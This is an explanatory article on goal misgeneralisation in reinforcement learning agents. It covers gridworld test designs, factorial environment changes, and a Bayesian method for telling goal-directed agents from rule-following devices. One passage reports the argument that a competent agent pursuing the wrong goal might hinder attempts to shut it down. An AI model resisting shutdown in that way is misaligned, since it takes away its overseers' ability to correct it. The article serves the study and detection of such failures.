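# Telling goal pursuit from mere competence by comparing an agent's trajectories

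## Two ways to fail in a new environment

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by giving it a numerical reward for some outcomes and adjusting it so that it gets the reward more often. An agent that has learned a task this way can still fail when its surroundings change. It may lose its competence, or it may stay competent but pursue the wrong goal. Researchers compare what the agent does across environments that differ in chosen ways to try to distinguish these failures from each other and from behaviour that can be explained without a goal.

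A gridworld, a board on which an agent moves one square at a time, gives a simple example of the problem. Suppose the board is nine squares by nine. In training, the agent always starts in the bottom left corner, and the goal is always on the centre square, eight moves away. After enough practice, the agent reaches the goal every time. The designers then move the start to the bottom right corner and the goal to the top right, and the agent fails to reach the goal.

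The *state* is whatever matters for what happens next, here the positions of the agent and the goal. An *action* is a move up, down, left or right. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states or observations and actions in one run. A *reward function* R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to each step from a state s, by an action a, to a next state s′. In this gridworld, the reward is 1 for arriving at the goal and 0 for anything else. A *Markov decision process* consists of the states, the actions, the reward function and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

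Training looks for a policy with a high expected return. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

With γ = 0.9, the shortest route to the centre earns 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48, because the reward arrives on the eighth move, at t = 7. A two-move detour lowers that to 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, so training favours the direct route. Moving the start and the goal is a *distribution shift*, a difference between an agent's training situations and its test situations.

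Several policies fit the training record equally well. One heads for the goal wherever it lies, and another heads for the centre square. A third has the right move stored for each square on the usual route and moves at random everywhere else. From the new corner, the goal-seeking policy walks straight up the right-hand edge and succeeds. The centre-seeking policy walks directly to the centre and earns nothing. The third policy's stored moves don't help from the new corner, so it wanders and, barring luck, also earns nothing. The trajectories distinguish these two failures, although both give a return of zero. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the possible outcomes in much the same way when they tested a formal definition of the wrong-goal failure on a gridworld.

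### Three questions that training leaves open

Discussions of such failures often conflate three questions: whether the agent is competent, whether a goal explains its behaviour, and whether that goal is the *intended goal*, the one the designers meant the reward function to teach. *Capability robustness* is the degree to which an agent stays competent after a distribution shift, whatever it is competent at. *Goal-directedness* is how well we can explain or predict an agent's behaviour by assuming that it pursues some goal. The goal that best explains its behaviour is its *apparent goal*. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this the behavioural objective.

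Competence and goal-directedness don't always go together. The stored route is perfectly competent on the training board, but a short list of moves describes it completely, so a goal adds nothing to the description. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) considers a mouse that moves towards a piece of cheese with probability 0.8. The cheese helps to predict the mouse's moves even though the mouse sometimes goes the wrong way. The paper's measure deliberately allows for every level of competence, so that an agent can count as having a goal without being optimal. The centre-seeking policy is competent and goal-directed, but its goal is not the intended one.

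An agent that succeeds in training may not be competent in a new environment, because on a single layout memorising the route works as well as learning to navigate. Langosco and colleagues argue that learning algorithms tend to memorise simple action sequences unless the training environments are diverse. Success in training also doesn't show that the agent pursues a goal, since a memorised route and a goal-seeking policy can produce the same eight moves.

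It is harder still to tell whether the goal is the intended one. Write p′ for the agent's position after a step, g for the position of the goal and c for the centre square. The intended reward function gives 1 when p′ = g, and an alternative gives 1 when p′ = c. In training g = c in every state, so the two functions give the same reward at every step. Each trajectory therefore has the same return under both functions, and so does each policy. More training on the same board cannot help to separate the two goals, because the reward signal would still be identical.

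Hubinger and colleagues give an example with mazes in which all the doors happen to be red, so rewarding an agent for reaching a door is equivalent to rewarding it for reaching something red. If the doors turn blue and other red objects appear, the agent may navigate reliably to the doors, or just as reliably to the red objects. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, explain that in learning systems generally, two settings of a model's parameters can both score well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in leaning towards some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random starting values of the parameters.

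The rewards need not even be identical. A lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) requires only that two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation and that, in some other situation, every policy optimal for the wrong objective does very badly by the right one. It proves that there is then a capable agent with the wrong objective that passes training and fails elsewhere, but not that training is likely to produce one. The pattern has turned up in small experiments. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study on DistShift, a gridworld whose training layout keeps the goal in the top right corner and the lava in one place. The learned policy solved that layout but had not generalised to the task of reaching the goal. The study tested this by moving the goal and the lava.

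### Robustness on two axes

The usual way to measure robustness is to compare an agent's score before and after the shift, which yields one number. In a short note, *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) proposed two dimensions instead, "something like" capabilities and alignment. The idea came out of his work with Hubinger, van Merwijk and Skalse on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, but did not fit naturally into that paper.

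That work concerns mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves run a search. Training searches for a model that scores well on a base objective, such as expected reward. The resulting model may in turn search for plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. This inner objective can match the base objective on the training distribution but differ from it elsewhere. In that case, Hubinger and colleagues write, the model's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not." Mikulik contrasted this with the case in which the model stops working competently. The model scores poorly on the base objective in both cases, so a single robustness score can't distinguish them.

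In the gridworld, the goal-seeking policy is robust in both capability and goal, while the centre-seeking policy is robust only in capability. The wandering policy has lost its capability, and the robustness of its goal is hard to make sense of. Random moves don't reveal a goal, and an agent that had the right goal but no idea how to reach it might move the same way. Behaviour therefore shows whether an agent's goal is robust only when the agent keeps enough of its capability. Mikulik offered the two-axis picture as an intuition and conceded that neither axis yet had an obvious grounding in measurable quantities, whereas the single score has a clear metric.

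Langosco and colleagues used the term "objective robustness failure" in an early public version of their paper. They later adopted "goal misgeneralisation", which Rohin Shah had proposed, partly so that one phenomenon would not have two names and partly to avoid confusion with *reward misspecification*. In reward misspecification, the designers write down the wrong reward function, and the agent does something unwanted that scores well on it. *Goal misgeneralisation* can happen even when the reward function is correct. The agent competently pursues some other goal after the shift and scores badly. In a *capability failure*, the agent loses competence after the shift and achieves no recognisable goal.

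The newer name, goal misgeneralisation, also involves fewer theoretical assumptions. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralisation can occur without mesa-optimisation, and the definition used by Shah and colleagues does not require the model to represent a goal internally. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the broader question of whether knowing an agent's training pipeline is enough to predict how it will behave in unfamiliar environments. It covers agents from more than 100 pipelines, each tested in more than 250 such environments.

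### Why competence can make matters worse

If robustness has two dimensions, more of it is not always better. Mikulik suggested that, for some systems, an agent that is "totally confused" in a new situation may be preferable to one that competently pursues the wrong objective. A sufficiently capable agent might, for instance, hinder attempts to shut it down if its skills extend to those situations. Langosco and colleagues similarly argue that an agent with the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while the risks from lost capability are those of accidents.

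Shah and colleagues studied an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. It had trained alongside an expert bot that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. Its total score was heavily negative, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

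This shows that a competent agent with the wrong goal can do worse than an incompetent one, but not that it always will. The environment contained penalties that only a skilled agent would keep running into. On the nine-by-nine board, both failures earn zero, and a confused controller of a heavy machine could do more harm than a competent one heading to slightly the wrong place. The argument is about the worst possible outcome, which gets worse as an agent with the wrong goal becomes more competent. For today's small test environments, it is a reason to distinguish the two failures, but it doesn't establish which does more harm.

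There is also a practical reason to distinguish the two failures, even when neither would be catastrophic. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the state following each action and one that estimates the reward of the predicted states. Better predictions should make the policy less prone to incompetence in new situations. But if the reward estimates are systematically biased, better predictions also make it plan more competently towards the wrong goal. A developer who sees only a low test score could apply the usual remedy of improving the predictions and make the failure worse.

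### When is it fair to ascribe a goal?

All of this assumes that it makes sense to say a program has a goal. For most of the measures in this field, the justification comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how a person might predict a chess computer's moves. From the *physical stance*, one would trace the machine's physical state and apply the laws of nature, which is hopeless in practice. From the *design stance*, one would work through its program, but even the designers of the best machines of the day could no longer do that. The remaining option is the *intentional stance*, in which one works out the best move, given the rules and aims of chess, and expects the computer to make it.

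Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes how to predict a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to desire. The prediction is that the system will act to further its goals in light of those beliefs. Dennett's later summary, *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), counts any system that this method predicts well as an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

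If we ascribe goals this freely, it seems that anything can have them. Dennett raised this objection himself, noting that one could describe the lectern in his lecture room as wanting to remain at the centre of the civilised world and therefore staying put. He answered that this description adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the desire to fit. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which turns Dennett's stances into a calculation, starts from similar cases. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain its parabolic path, which Newtonian physics predicts directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "if too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, only reacts to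 the position on the board, but a mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numerical weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and useful.

On this account, saying that an agent has a goal is a claim about predicting its behaviour, and predictions can be scored. Orseau and colleagues compare how well goals and input-output rules explain a trajectory. MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better than chance a goal predicts the agent's actions. Shah and colleagues draw on the intentional stance to describe when behaviour counts as consistent with a goal.

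Researchers disagree about how objective the result is. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) reads the intentional stance as roughly the claim that no observer-independent truth settles whether a system is a goal-directed agent. Dennett was more of a realist than that. He held that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but that whether it then succeeds is a perfectly objective matter. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) stresses that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and casts doubt on the idea that behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. Hubinger and colleagues use an internal criterion instead of a behavioural one, counting a system as an optimiser only if it actually runs a search inside. The only objective one could infer from a bottle cap's behaviour is to behave like a bottle cap. It keeps water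 in the bottle without searching for anything, so by their definition it is not an optimiser.

A method that works from trajectories therefore yields apparent goals, and the lectern shows that such a goal is meaningful only if it does more than fit behaviour already observed. Suppose someone watches the gridworld agent in training and concludes that it heads for the centre square. Every run they watched ended there, so the goal fits by construction, and a list of eight moves fits just as well. The claim gains support only if it correctly predicts where the agent will go from an untried start, on a board where the rival explanations predict something else.

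## Choosing environment changes that separate the explanations

A board of five columns and five rows is small enough to work out by hand what each rival explanation predicts. Each square is written as (column, row), counting from the bottom left. In training, the agent starts at (1,1), facing right, and a visible goal marker is at (5,3), halfway up the right-hand edge. There are no inner walls. The agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay still, and it stays in place if it pushes against a wall. A run ends when the agent reaches the marker. The agent always goes right four times and then up twice, which is one of the shortest routes.

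At least five policies would produce that trajectory:

- The *move list* is a memorised sequence: right four times, up twice, then stay.
- The *wall reflex* goes straight ahead. At a wall it turns left until the way is free, then goes on.
- The *lookup table* holds one move for each square: right in the first four columns, and up or down towards (5,3) in the last. At (5,3) it stays.
- The *old-cell planner* looks at the walls, computes a shortest route to (5,3) and stays there. Where routes tie, it moves right first.
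- The *marker planner* does the same, but its target is the marker, wherever that is. Without a marker it stays put.

We now make four changes, one at a time: we move the start to (1,5), with the agent still facing right; move the marker to (3,5), on the top edge; put a wall in (3,1), on the usual route; and remove the marker. In the three versions with a marker, the shortest route to it is still six moves. Each run stops after nine moves, one and a half times the shortest route. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio to limit a language model crossing grids. The table shows where each policy ends up.

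| Policy | Move the start | Move the marker | Block the route | Remove the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move list | (5,5), a miss | (5,3), the old cell | (2,3), a miss | (5,3), the old cell |
| Wall reflex | (1,4), a miss | (4,5), a miss | (1,2), a miss | (4,5), past the old cell |
| Lookup table | Marker | (5,3), the old cell | Stuck at (2,1) | (5,3), the old cell |
| Old-cell planner | Marker | (5,3), the old cell | Marker | (5,3), the old cell |
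| Marker planner | Marker | Marker | Marker | Stays at (1,1) |

When the starting square changes, the move list runs along the top edge to (5,5) and then keeps pushing up against the wall. The wall reflex reaches the same corner, turns back and follows the edge of the board. It would reach the marker on move 18, twice the limit. The lookup table has an entry for every square, so it goes right four times and down twice. Both planners take the same route.

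When the marker moves, three policies repeat the training route and stop at (5,3), because they don't use the marker to choose their moves. The wall reflex doesn't use the marker either, but it walks straight past (5,3) because the run no longer ends there. It would step on the marker by accident on move ten. The marker planner goes right twice and up four times.

With a wall in (3,1), the move list takes one step right, bumps into the wall three times and goes up twice. The wall reflex turns upward at (2,1) and circles the first two columns indefinitely. The lookup table's entry for (2,1) is "right", so it pushes against the wall until time runs out. Both planners go up one row, right three times and up again, still six moves in all. With the marker removed, the first four policies follow their training route, and the wall reflex again keeps walking. The marker planner has no target.

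Moving the marker therefore separates the marker planner from the lookup table and the old-cell planner, which both still go to the old cell. Only blocking the route separates those two. On the open board, the table stores the same move that the old-cell planner would compute at each square, so they take the same path from every start. Moving or removing the marker doesn't affect either path, because neither uses the marker. Changing the walls can make their paths differ, because only the planner takes the walls into account.

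Experimenters used the same reasoning on rats long before anyone applied it to software. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews experiments with a plus-shaped maze in which a rat always started in one arm and always found food in another. The rat could have learned where the food was or merely to turn right, and its behaviour in training looked the same either way. Starting it from the opposite arm separated the two explanations, because a right turn now led away from the food. An earlier version of the experiment moved the only visual landmark instead. Whether rats learned the place or the turn depended on the amount of training, the visual surroundings and the animal's emotional arousal, so a conclusion about one trained agent may not hold for another with a different training history.

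### Which changes test the goal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a definition that helps to sort such changes. They call a single layout of the environment a level, θ. Let R be the intended reward function and R̃ a proxy, such as a reward for reaching the old cell, and let V^R(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π on that level under R. The level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

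argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ).

A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a return under R that is more than C below the best possible. With the marker at (3,5) and a discount factor of 0.9, the best return is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, while a policy that walks to the old cell at (5,3) and stays there earns nothing. The level is therefore C-distinguishing for any C below 0.59. Moving only the start or only blocking the route tests only how well the agent reaches the marker. The resulting level is not distinguishing, because the marker is still in the old cell.

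The definition concerns training signals, so it can exclude levels that are useful for testing. Without a marker, every policy earns zero under R, so the level is non-distinguishing, but the marker planner still behaves quite differently from the others. Removing the marker also shows whether an agent that follows a visible marker goes to the old cell when it can't see one, which moving the marker alone would not reveal.

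The definition also requires only that *some* proxy-optimal policy does badly. If the marker had moved to (4,1), the lookup-table policy would have crossed it on the way to (5,3) and been counted as a success. The new position should be off the routes to the old cell, and if chance hits are still possible, the tester needs a baseline rate for them.

### Detours and outdated maps

Blocking the route can also mislead. Suppose the old-cell planner works from a remembered map instead of looking at the walls. The map doesn't include the new wall, so the planner pushes right at (2,1), exactly as the lookup table does. The planner still has the same goal but can no longer reach it, which is a capability failure.

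One remedy is to let the agent discover the wall and then return it to the start. A planner that corrects its map will go round. A lookup table that learns from rewards would also find the way round eventually, so the agent has to be tested before it has time to relearn. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) ran this test in simulated mazes in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*. They repeatedly dropped the agent next to a new barrier, so that it learned about the barrier only there, and then examined its choices from the original start before it made any more journeys. A full planner chose the detour at once, but an agent with stored values, the counterpart of the lookup table, did not.

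They also tested an agent that falls between the two. It stores M(s, s′), the discounted time it expects to spend in each square s′ after starting from s, and it separately learns a reward weight w(s′) for each square. The value of a square is then

V(s) = Σ_s′ M(s, s′) w(s′).

When a reward appears in a new place, changing one weight updates all the values, so this agent took the shortest route to the new reward on its first attempt. A barrier makes the entries of M wrong for many squares, but experience beside the barrier corrects only the entries for the square where the agent stood, so from the starting square it still headed for the barrier. Following a moved reward therefore doesn't show that an agent plans. Russek and colleagues tried a wide range of settings and found none that let an agent pass a test it was shown to fail.

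A detour is a stronger test of planning when it first leads away from the goal, because an agent that sometimes moves at random can get around a single blocked square. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) ran rats, people and simulated agents through 25 layouts of a ten-by-ten maze with removable floor sections. Agents with stored values tended to stay near the blocked route, and often failed when the new path started in the wrong direction. The planning agents did better overall, but when a new layout made their maps wrong, they had to explore extensively before they could plan again, so poor first runs don't rule out planning.

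The review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes a further refinement that uses a maze with a short, a medium and a long path. A boulder can block either the short path alone or a stretch that the short and medium paths share. A planner that has found the boulder can tell from its map whether the medium path is still open. A fixed rule such as "if the short path is blocked, take the medium one" would work in the first case and fail in the second.

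Passing a detour test doesn't prove that the agent plans. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) used this kind of test to score how quickly a learning method adapts to a local change, and proposed the score as a measure of planning with a learned model. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) argues that the score shows little beyond whether a method adapts, since other techniques also reduce the retraining needed. On the five-by-five board, a larger lookup table with entries for every arrangement of walls would also pass, so the blocked route rules out the table with one move per square but not every lookup table.

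### Crossing goal changes with capability changes

So far each board has differed from training in one way. In a full factorial design, the tester runs every combination of the changes. The marker can be in two positions and the usual route can be open or blocked, so there are four boards.

A hypothetical *fallback agent* shows what the extra board adds. If its usual route to the marker is open, it goes to the marker. If a wall blocks that route, it takes a clumsy eight-move route to the old cell instead.

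| Policy | No change | Move the marker | Block the route | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Marker | Old cell | Stuck | Stuck |
| Old-cell planner | Marker | Old cell | Marker | Old cell |
| Marker planner | Marker | Marker | Marker | Marker |
| Fallback agent | Marker | Marker | Marker, 8 moves | Old cell, 8 moves |

When the route is blocked, the fallback agent is both less capable and headed for the wrong goal, but changing one thing at a time doesn't reveal the wrong goal. The agent follows the marker if it moves while the route is open. If the route is blocked and the marker stays in its old place, the agent arrives two moves late but within the limit, and nobody can tell that it was heading for the old cell because the marker is there. The wrong goal shows only on the board with both changes. The lookup table gets stuck on that board, which gives no evidence of where it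 was going. Its preference for the old cell shows only when the marker moves and the route stays open. A tester who ran only the board with both changes would record a capability failure for the table and miss its wrong goal.

The effect that appears only in combination is called an interaction. Let s be the share of runs that reach the marker, with a first subscript of 1 if the marker has moved and a second of 1 if the route is blocked. The interaction is

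(s₁₁ − s₀₁) − (s₁₀ − s₀₀).

For the fallback agent, this difference is (0 − 1) − (1 − 1) = −1, although each change on its own leaves its success rate at 1. For either planner it is 0. For the lookup table it is +1, but only because either change alone already makes it miss the marker, so adding the second cannot lower its success rate further. The success rate is too coarse here, so the tester should record where each run ended and how many moves it took.

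Factorial designs grow quickly. Adding the moved start doubles the four boards to eight. Arghal and colleagues crossed five grid sizes with six obstacle densities and generated ten grids for each pair, making 300 grids, with ten runs on each. Both factors vary difficulty, but a test for a misdirected agent needs at least one factor that separates the candidate goals.

### Keeping the difficulty equal

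If the tester moves the marker somewhere harder to reach, an agent that still wants it may fail for lack of skill, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the agent's goal has changed. Arghal and colleagues found that their language model chose fewer optimal moves as grids grew larger or more crowded, so even a modest difference in difficulty could affect the result.

Path length is the easiest thing to match. On the five-by-five board, the moved marker is six steps from the start, the same distance as the original marker, and the layout is the training board mirrored across its diagonal. Reflections and rotations preserve both path length and the arrangement of obstacles.

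Crossing the changes makes exact matching harder. The open board has fifteen shortest routes to either marker position. A wall in (3,1) closes six of the routes to (5,3) but only one of the routes to (3,5), so the board with both changes is a little easier than the board with the wall alone. Mirroring the wall to (1,3) would equalise the counts, but the wall would no longer be on the agent's preferred route. No single wall does both, so a careful tester would run both versions.

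Obstacles and rewards can also differ in less visible ways. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to collect keys and spend them on opening chests. Some levels had three keys and ten chests, and others had ten keys and three chests. The mouse can open at most three chests on either kind of level, but the researchers note that it rarely earns a high return by chance on the second kind, because there are few chests to come across.

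The agent should also be able to see the change. If a wall hides the marker, the agent may go to the old cell because it has no better information. Arghal and colleagues gave their model the whole grid for this kind of reason. When they tried language models with only a partial view, the models kept retracing their steps, which made it hard to tell whether they lacked skill or weren't pursuing the goal. If the change adds an object, the natural control is an identical board without it. Arghal and colleagues used such a pair to test whether a useless key drew the model off course.

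Testing a reference agent on both the original and the changed boards can reveal differences in difficulty that nobody thought to measure. If a reference agent with the intended goal does equally well on both, a drop in the tested agent's score is much harder to attribute to difficulty. Because some of their test mazes were unsolvable, Abdel Sadek and colleagues used agents trained entirely on distinguishing levels as a reference for the highest return one could expect.

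### What to fix in advance

The first step is to list the candidate goals, such as the marker, the old cell and the right-hand edge, before seeing where the agent goes. When the start was moved, the move list finished in the top right corner, and saying afterwards that it wanted the corner would be as empty as saying that the lectern wants to stay put. Listing the goals beforehand prevents this and shows which boards are still missing. On the boards above, for example, an agent that seeks the right-hand edge could look like one that seeks the old cell. Langosco and colleagues faced a similar ambiguity with a video-game agent that might have been moving right or moving to the end wall, so they built a version of the game in which the agent could walk through the wall.

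*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives a systematic way to choose boards. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. In the paper's example, an agent takes the shortest route to a square x and sometimes passes through a square y on the way. The agent may be rewarded only at x, or it may also get a smaller reward at y. Adding walls shows that y matters, and a further maze shows that the agent prefers y when y is at most four steps away and x is at least eleven. Walls can therefore be used to measure how strongly an agent favours one goal over another. The paper's algorithm picks each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible in the worst case. In simulations on ten-by-ten grids, where the largest reward was 10, the best single-maze method tried still left an error of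 more than 5. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also chooses a sequence of environments for an expert to act in. Experimenters can choose boards as results come in and still plan ahead, as long as they fix the rule for choosing them.

The competence criterion should not depend on reaching the intended goal, or every agent that pursues a different goal will count as incompetent. On the small board, an agent could count as competent if it reaches any listed candidate goal within nine moves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues diagnosed goal misgeneralisation when an agent earned both a high intended return where the intended and proxy goals coincide and a high proxy return where they differ.

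The number of runs needed depends on how random the agent is. If it were equally likely to end at the marker or the old cell, seven or more out of ten runs would still end at the old cell about 17% of the time. Seventy or more out of a hundred would do so less than 0.01% of the time. But a hundred runs on one board are weak evidence about other boards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and the mouse's start fixed and moved only the cheese, through 122 positions. Some policies succeeded in only part of the maze, so testing a single position could have led to either conclusion. For each method, they mapped one of eight trained policies, and separately trained agents may also differ. The plan should therefore set the number of agents and boards as well as the number of runs.

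Finally, the plan needs a rule for undecided results. A tester might name an apparent goal only if at least 80% of the competent runs on distinguishing boards end at the same candidate, and record a capability failure only if most runs reach no candidate and a reference agent succeeds on the same boards. Any result between these stays undecided. An agent's goal also stays undecided if the agent was tested only on boards where the candidates coincide. If an agent stands still when the marker is gone, that result is undecided too, because the agent may be a marker planner with no target or may have lost the ability to move. The tester can tell which only from the agent's runs on the other boards.

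## Testing whether a goal or a rule explains a trajectory better

On the five-by-five board, each policy made definite predictions, so a tester could compare them by hand. But real agents make mistakes, and there are far too many possible rules to list. Orseau and colleagues instead use a trajectory to calculate the probability that the system is an agent rather than a *device*. We describe an agent by its goal, and a device by a direct rule from inputs to actions.

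Inverse reinforcement learning can't test whether a goal explains a trajectory better than a rule does, because it assumes there is a goal and only infers which one. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) uses Bayesian inference of this kind to model how people infer goals from other people's actions. Orseau and colleagues also consider the possibility that a trajectory can be explained without a goal.

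### Four steps to a probability

At each time step, the system receives an observation x and returns an action y. The *likelihood* of an explanation is the probability it assigns to the actions the system took, given the observations.

The first step is to build the *device model*. The tester takes a set of rules, gives each rule d a weight w_d in advance so that the weights add up to 1, and averages the likelihoods:

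M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d d(y | x).

The second step is to build the *agent model* in the same way from a set of candidate goals. Each goal is a reward function u, and π_u is the behaviour we would expect from an agent pursuing it:

M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u π_u(y | x).

The third step gives the two models equal prior probability, one half each. The fourth applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The halves cancel, which leaves

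P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Each model averages over its possible explanations, so a larger set is more likely to include one that fits but gives each one less weight. If one of 400 equally weighted goals predicts the actions perfectly and the rest give them zero probability, the agent model's likelihood is only 1/400.

### What a goal predicts

For each candidate goal, the tester works out the best actions in every state, given a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An agent with that goal takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε, each being equally likely, and some other action with probability ε.

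Nobody knows the error rate ε, so Orseau and colleagues average over all values from 0 to 1. Let A be the number of actions and b_k the number of best actions at step k. Of the T steps, let T₊ be those on which the agent took a best action and T₋ the others. The average has a closed form:

π_u = ∏ (1/b_k) × ∏ 1/(A − b_k) × T₊! T₋! / (T + 1)!

The first product runs over the steps where the agent takes a best action, and the second runs over the other steps. The last factor is the integral of (1 − ε)^T₊ ε^T₋ over ε.

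When each step has one best action and the agent always takes it, the likelihood of T moves is 1/(T + 1). It falls slowly because every correct move makes a low error rate more credible. The predicted chance of a best action is 1/2 on the first move, 2/3 on the second and 3/4 on the third, and these fractions multiply to 1/(T + 1). A single mistake in ten moves reduces the likelihood from 1/11 to 1/330.

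### What a rule predicts

The devices in the paper's gridworld see only the next cell in the direction of their last move. That cell may contain a wall, a balloon in one of four colours, or nothing. A device chooses its next move based on this observation and its last action, so there are 6 × 4 = 24 possible contexts. With four possible actions in each context, there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules.

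Orseau and colleagues don't add these up one by one. They let each context have its own probabilities for the four actions and average over all such probabilities, treating them as equally likely beforehand. If the system was in context c a total of T_c times and took action i on T_{c,i} of them, the likelihood is

M_d = ∏_c (A − 1)! ∏_i T_{c,i}! / (T_c + A − 1)!

The formula depends only on counts. With four actions, the first move in a new context gets probability 1/4. If the system repeats that move whenever the context recurs, its probability rises to 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on. Contexts that never come up contribute a factor of 1. A device explanation therefore does better the fewer contexts a path produces and the more consistently the system acts in each.

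### One corridor and two routes

A corridor one square wide runs from a hall on the left to a dead end on the right. An agent starts ten squares from the dead end and moves right ten times. Its goal is the last square, which looks empty, so a device can't react to it. The other candidate goals are all in the hall, behind the agent's starting square. For each goal, exactly one of the four actions is best at each step.

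All ten moves are correct for the true goal, which gives 1/11. They are all wrong for a goal in the hall, which gives (1/3)¹⁰ × 1/11, or about 1 in 650,000.

In the device model, the first move has no previous action, so this example treats the start of a run as a separate context and gives that move a probability of 1/4. The other nine moves share the context "empty cell ahead, last moved right" and together have a probability of 3! × 9!/12! = 1/220. The device likelihood is therefore 1/4 × 1/220 = 1/880.

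With four equally weighted candidate goals, the likelihood of the trajectory under the agent model is about 1/44. That is twenty times its likelihood under the device model, so the probability of "agent" is about 0.95. With 400 candidates, the likelihood under the agent model falls to about 1/4,400 and the probability of "agent" to about 0.17, even though the moves are the same. Because the run is short and a simple rule fits it well, the result depends on how many goals the tester considers.

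The run is much better evidence of which goal the agent would have than of whether it has one. Even with 400 candidate goals, the dead end accounts for more than 99% of the agent model's likelihood. Inverse reinforcement learning would therefore assign the dead end a high probability of being the goal, although the comparison with devices favours a rule over a goal by about five to one.

In a second run, a side passage, also one square wide, joins the corridor from above at the first run's starting square. The agent starts ten squares up this passage. It moves down ten times, meets a wall, turns, and moves right ten times to the same dead end.

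Over the two runs, the agent makes 30 moves, all correct for the true goal, so the likelihood under that goal is 1/31. Scoring the runs jointly keeps the goal the same in both, so the weight of 1/400 applies only once, and the agent model gives about 1/12,400. The device model has to account for four contexts:

| Context | What the agent did | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a run | Right once, down once | 1/20 |
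| Empty cell ahead, last moved right | Right 18 times | 1/1,330 |
| Empty cell ahead, last moved down | Down 9 times | 1/220 |
| Wall ahead, last moved down | Right once | 1/4 |

The product is about 1 in 23.4 million, and the probability of "agent" rises to 0.9995. One goal explains both routes, while the device model needs separate entries for going down and for turning at the wall, and can't account for why the two runs begin differently.

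The second run provides most of the evidence. Scored alone with 400 candidate goals, it already gives about 0.99, because it contains a turn. The first run is straight, so a tester who had watched only that run could not have reached the same conclusion.

### Why repeating a run is not enough

The same formulas also give a probability of about 0.999 from ten identical copies of the straight run. That result can't be evidence of a goal, because the rule "keep moving right" predicts the tenth copy as well as any goal does.

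This happens because the two models treat mistakes differently. The agent model has one error rate for all situations, and its estimate of that rate quickly settles at a low value. The device model estimates separately for each context how unlikely the three other actions are. It assigns them slightly more probability, so it falls further behind the agent model with every repetition.

Orseau and colleagues first describe devices as fixed rules that occasionally err, much like their agents, before they move to separate probabilities for each context. We can repeat the calculation with something close to that first description. Each device now has one fixed action per context and a single error rate, averaged from 0 to 1 just as it is for goals. All tables of actions are equally likely beforehand. With 400 candidate goals, the probabilities of "agent" are:

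| Evidence | Separate probabilities in each context | Fixed actions, one error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight run, once | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Straight run, ten times | 0.999 | 0.04 |
| Straight run and side-passage run | 0.9995 | 0.96 |

When both models treat errors the same way, repeating the straight run changes almost nothing, but the second route still raises the probability from 0.04 to 0.96. A set of trajectories can therefore distinguish between explanations that one trajectory can't, provided the runs differ in ways that matter to those explanations. If a high probability comes only from repetition, the tester should check it against a device model with matched errors.

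### The six original trajectories

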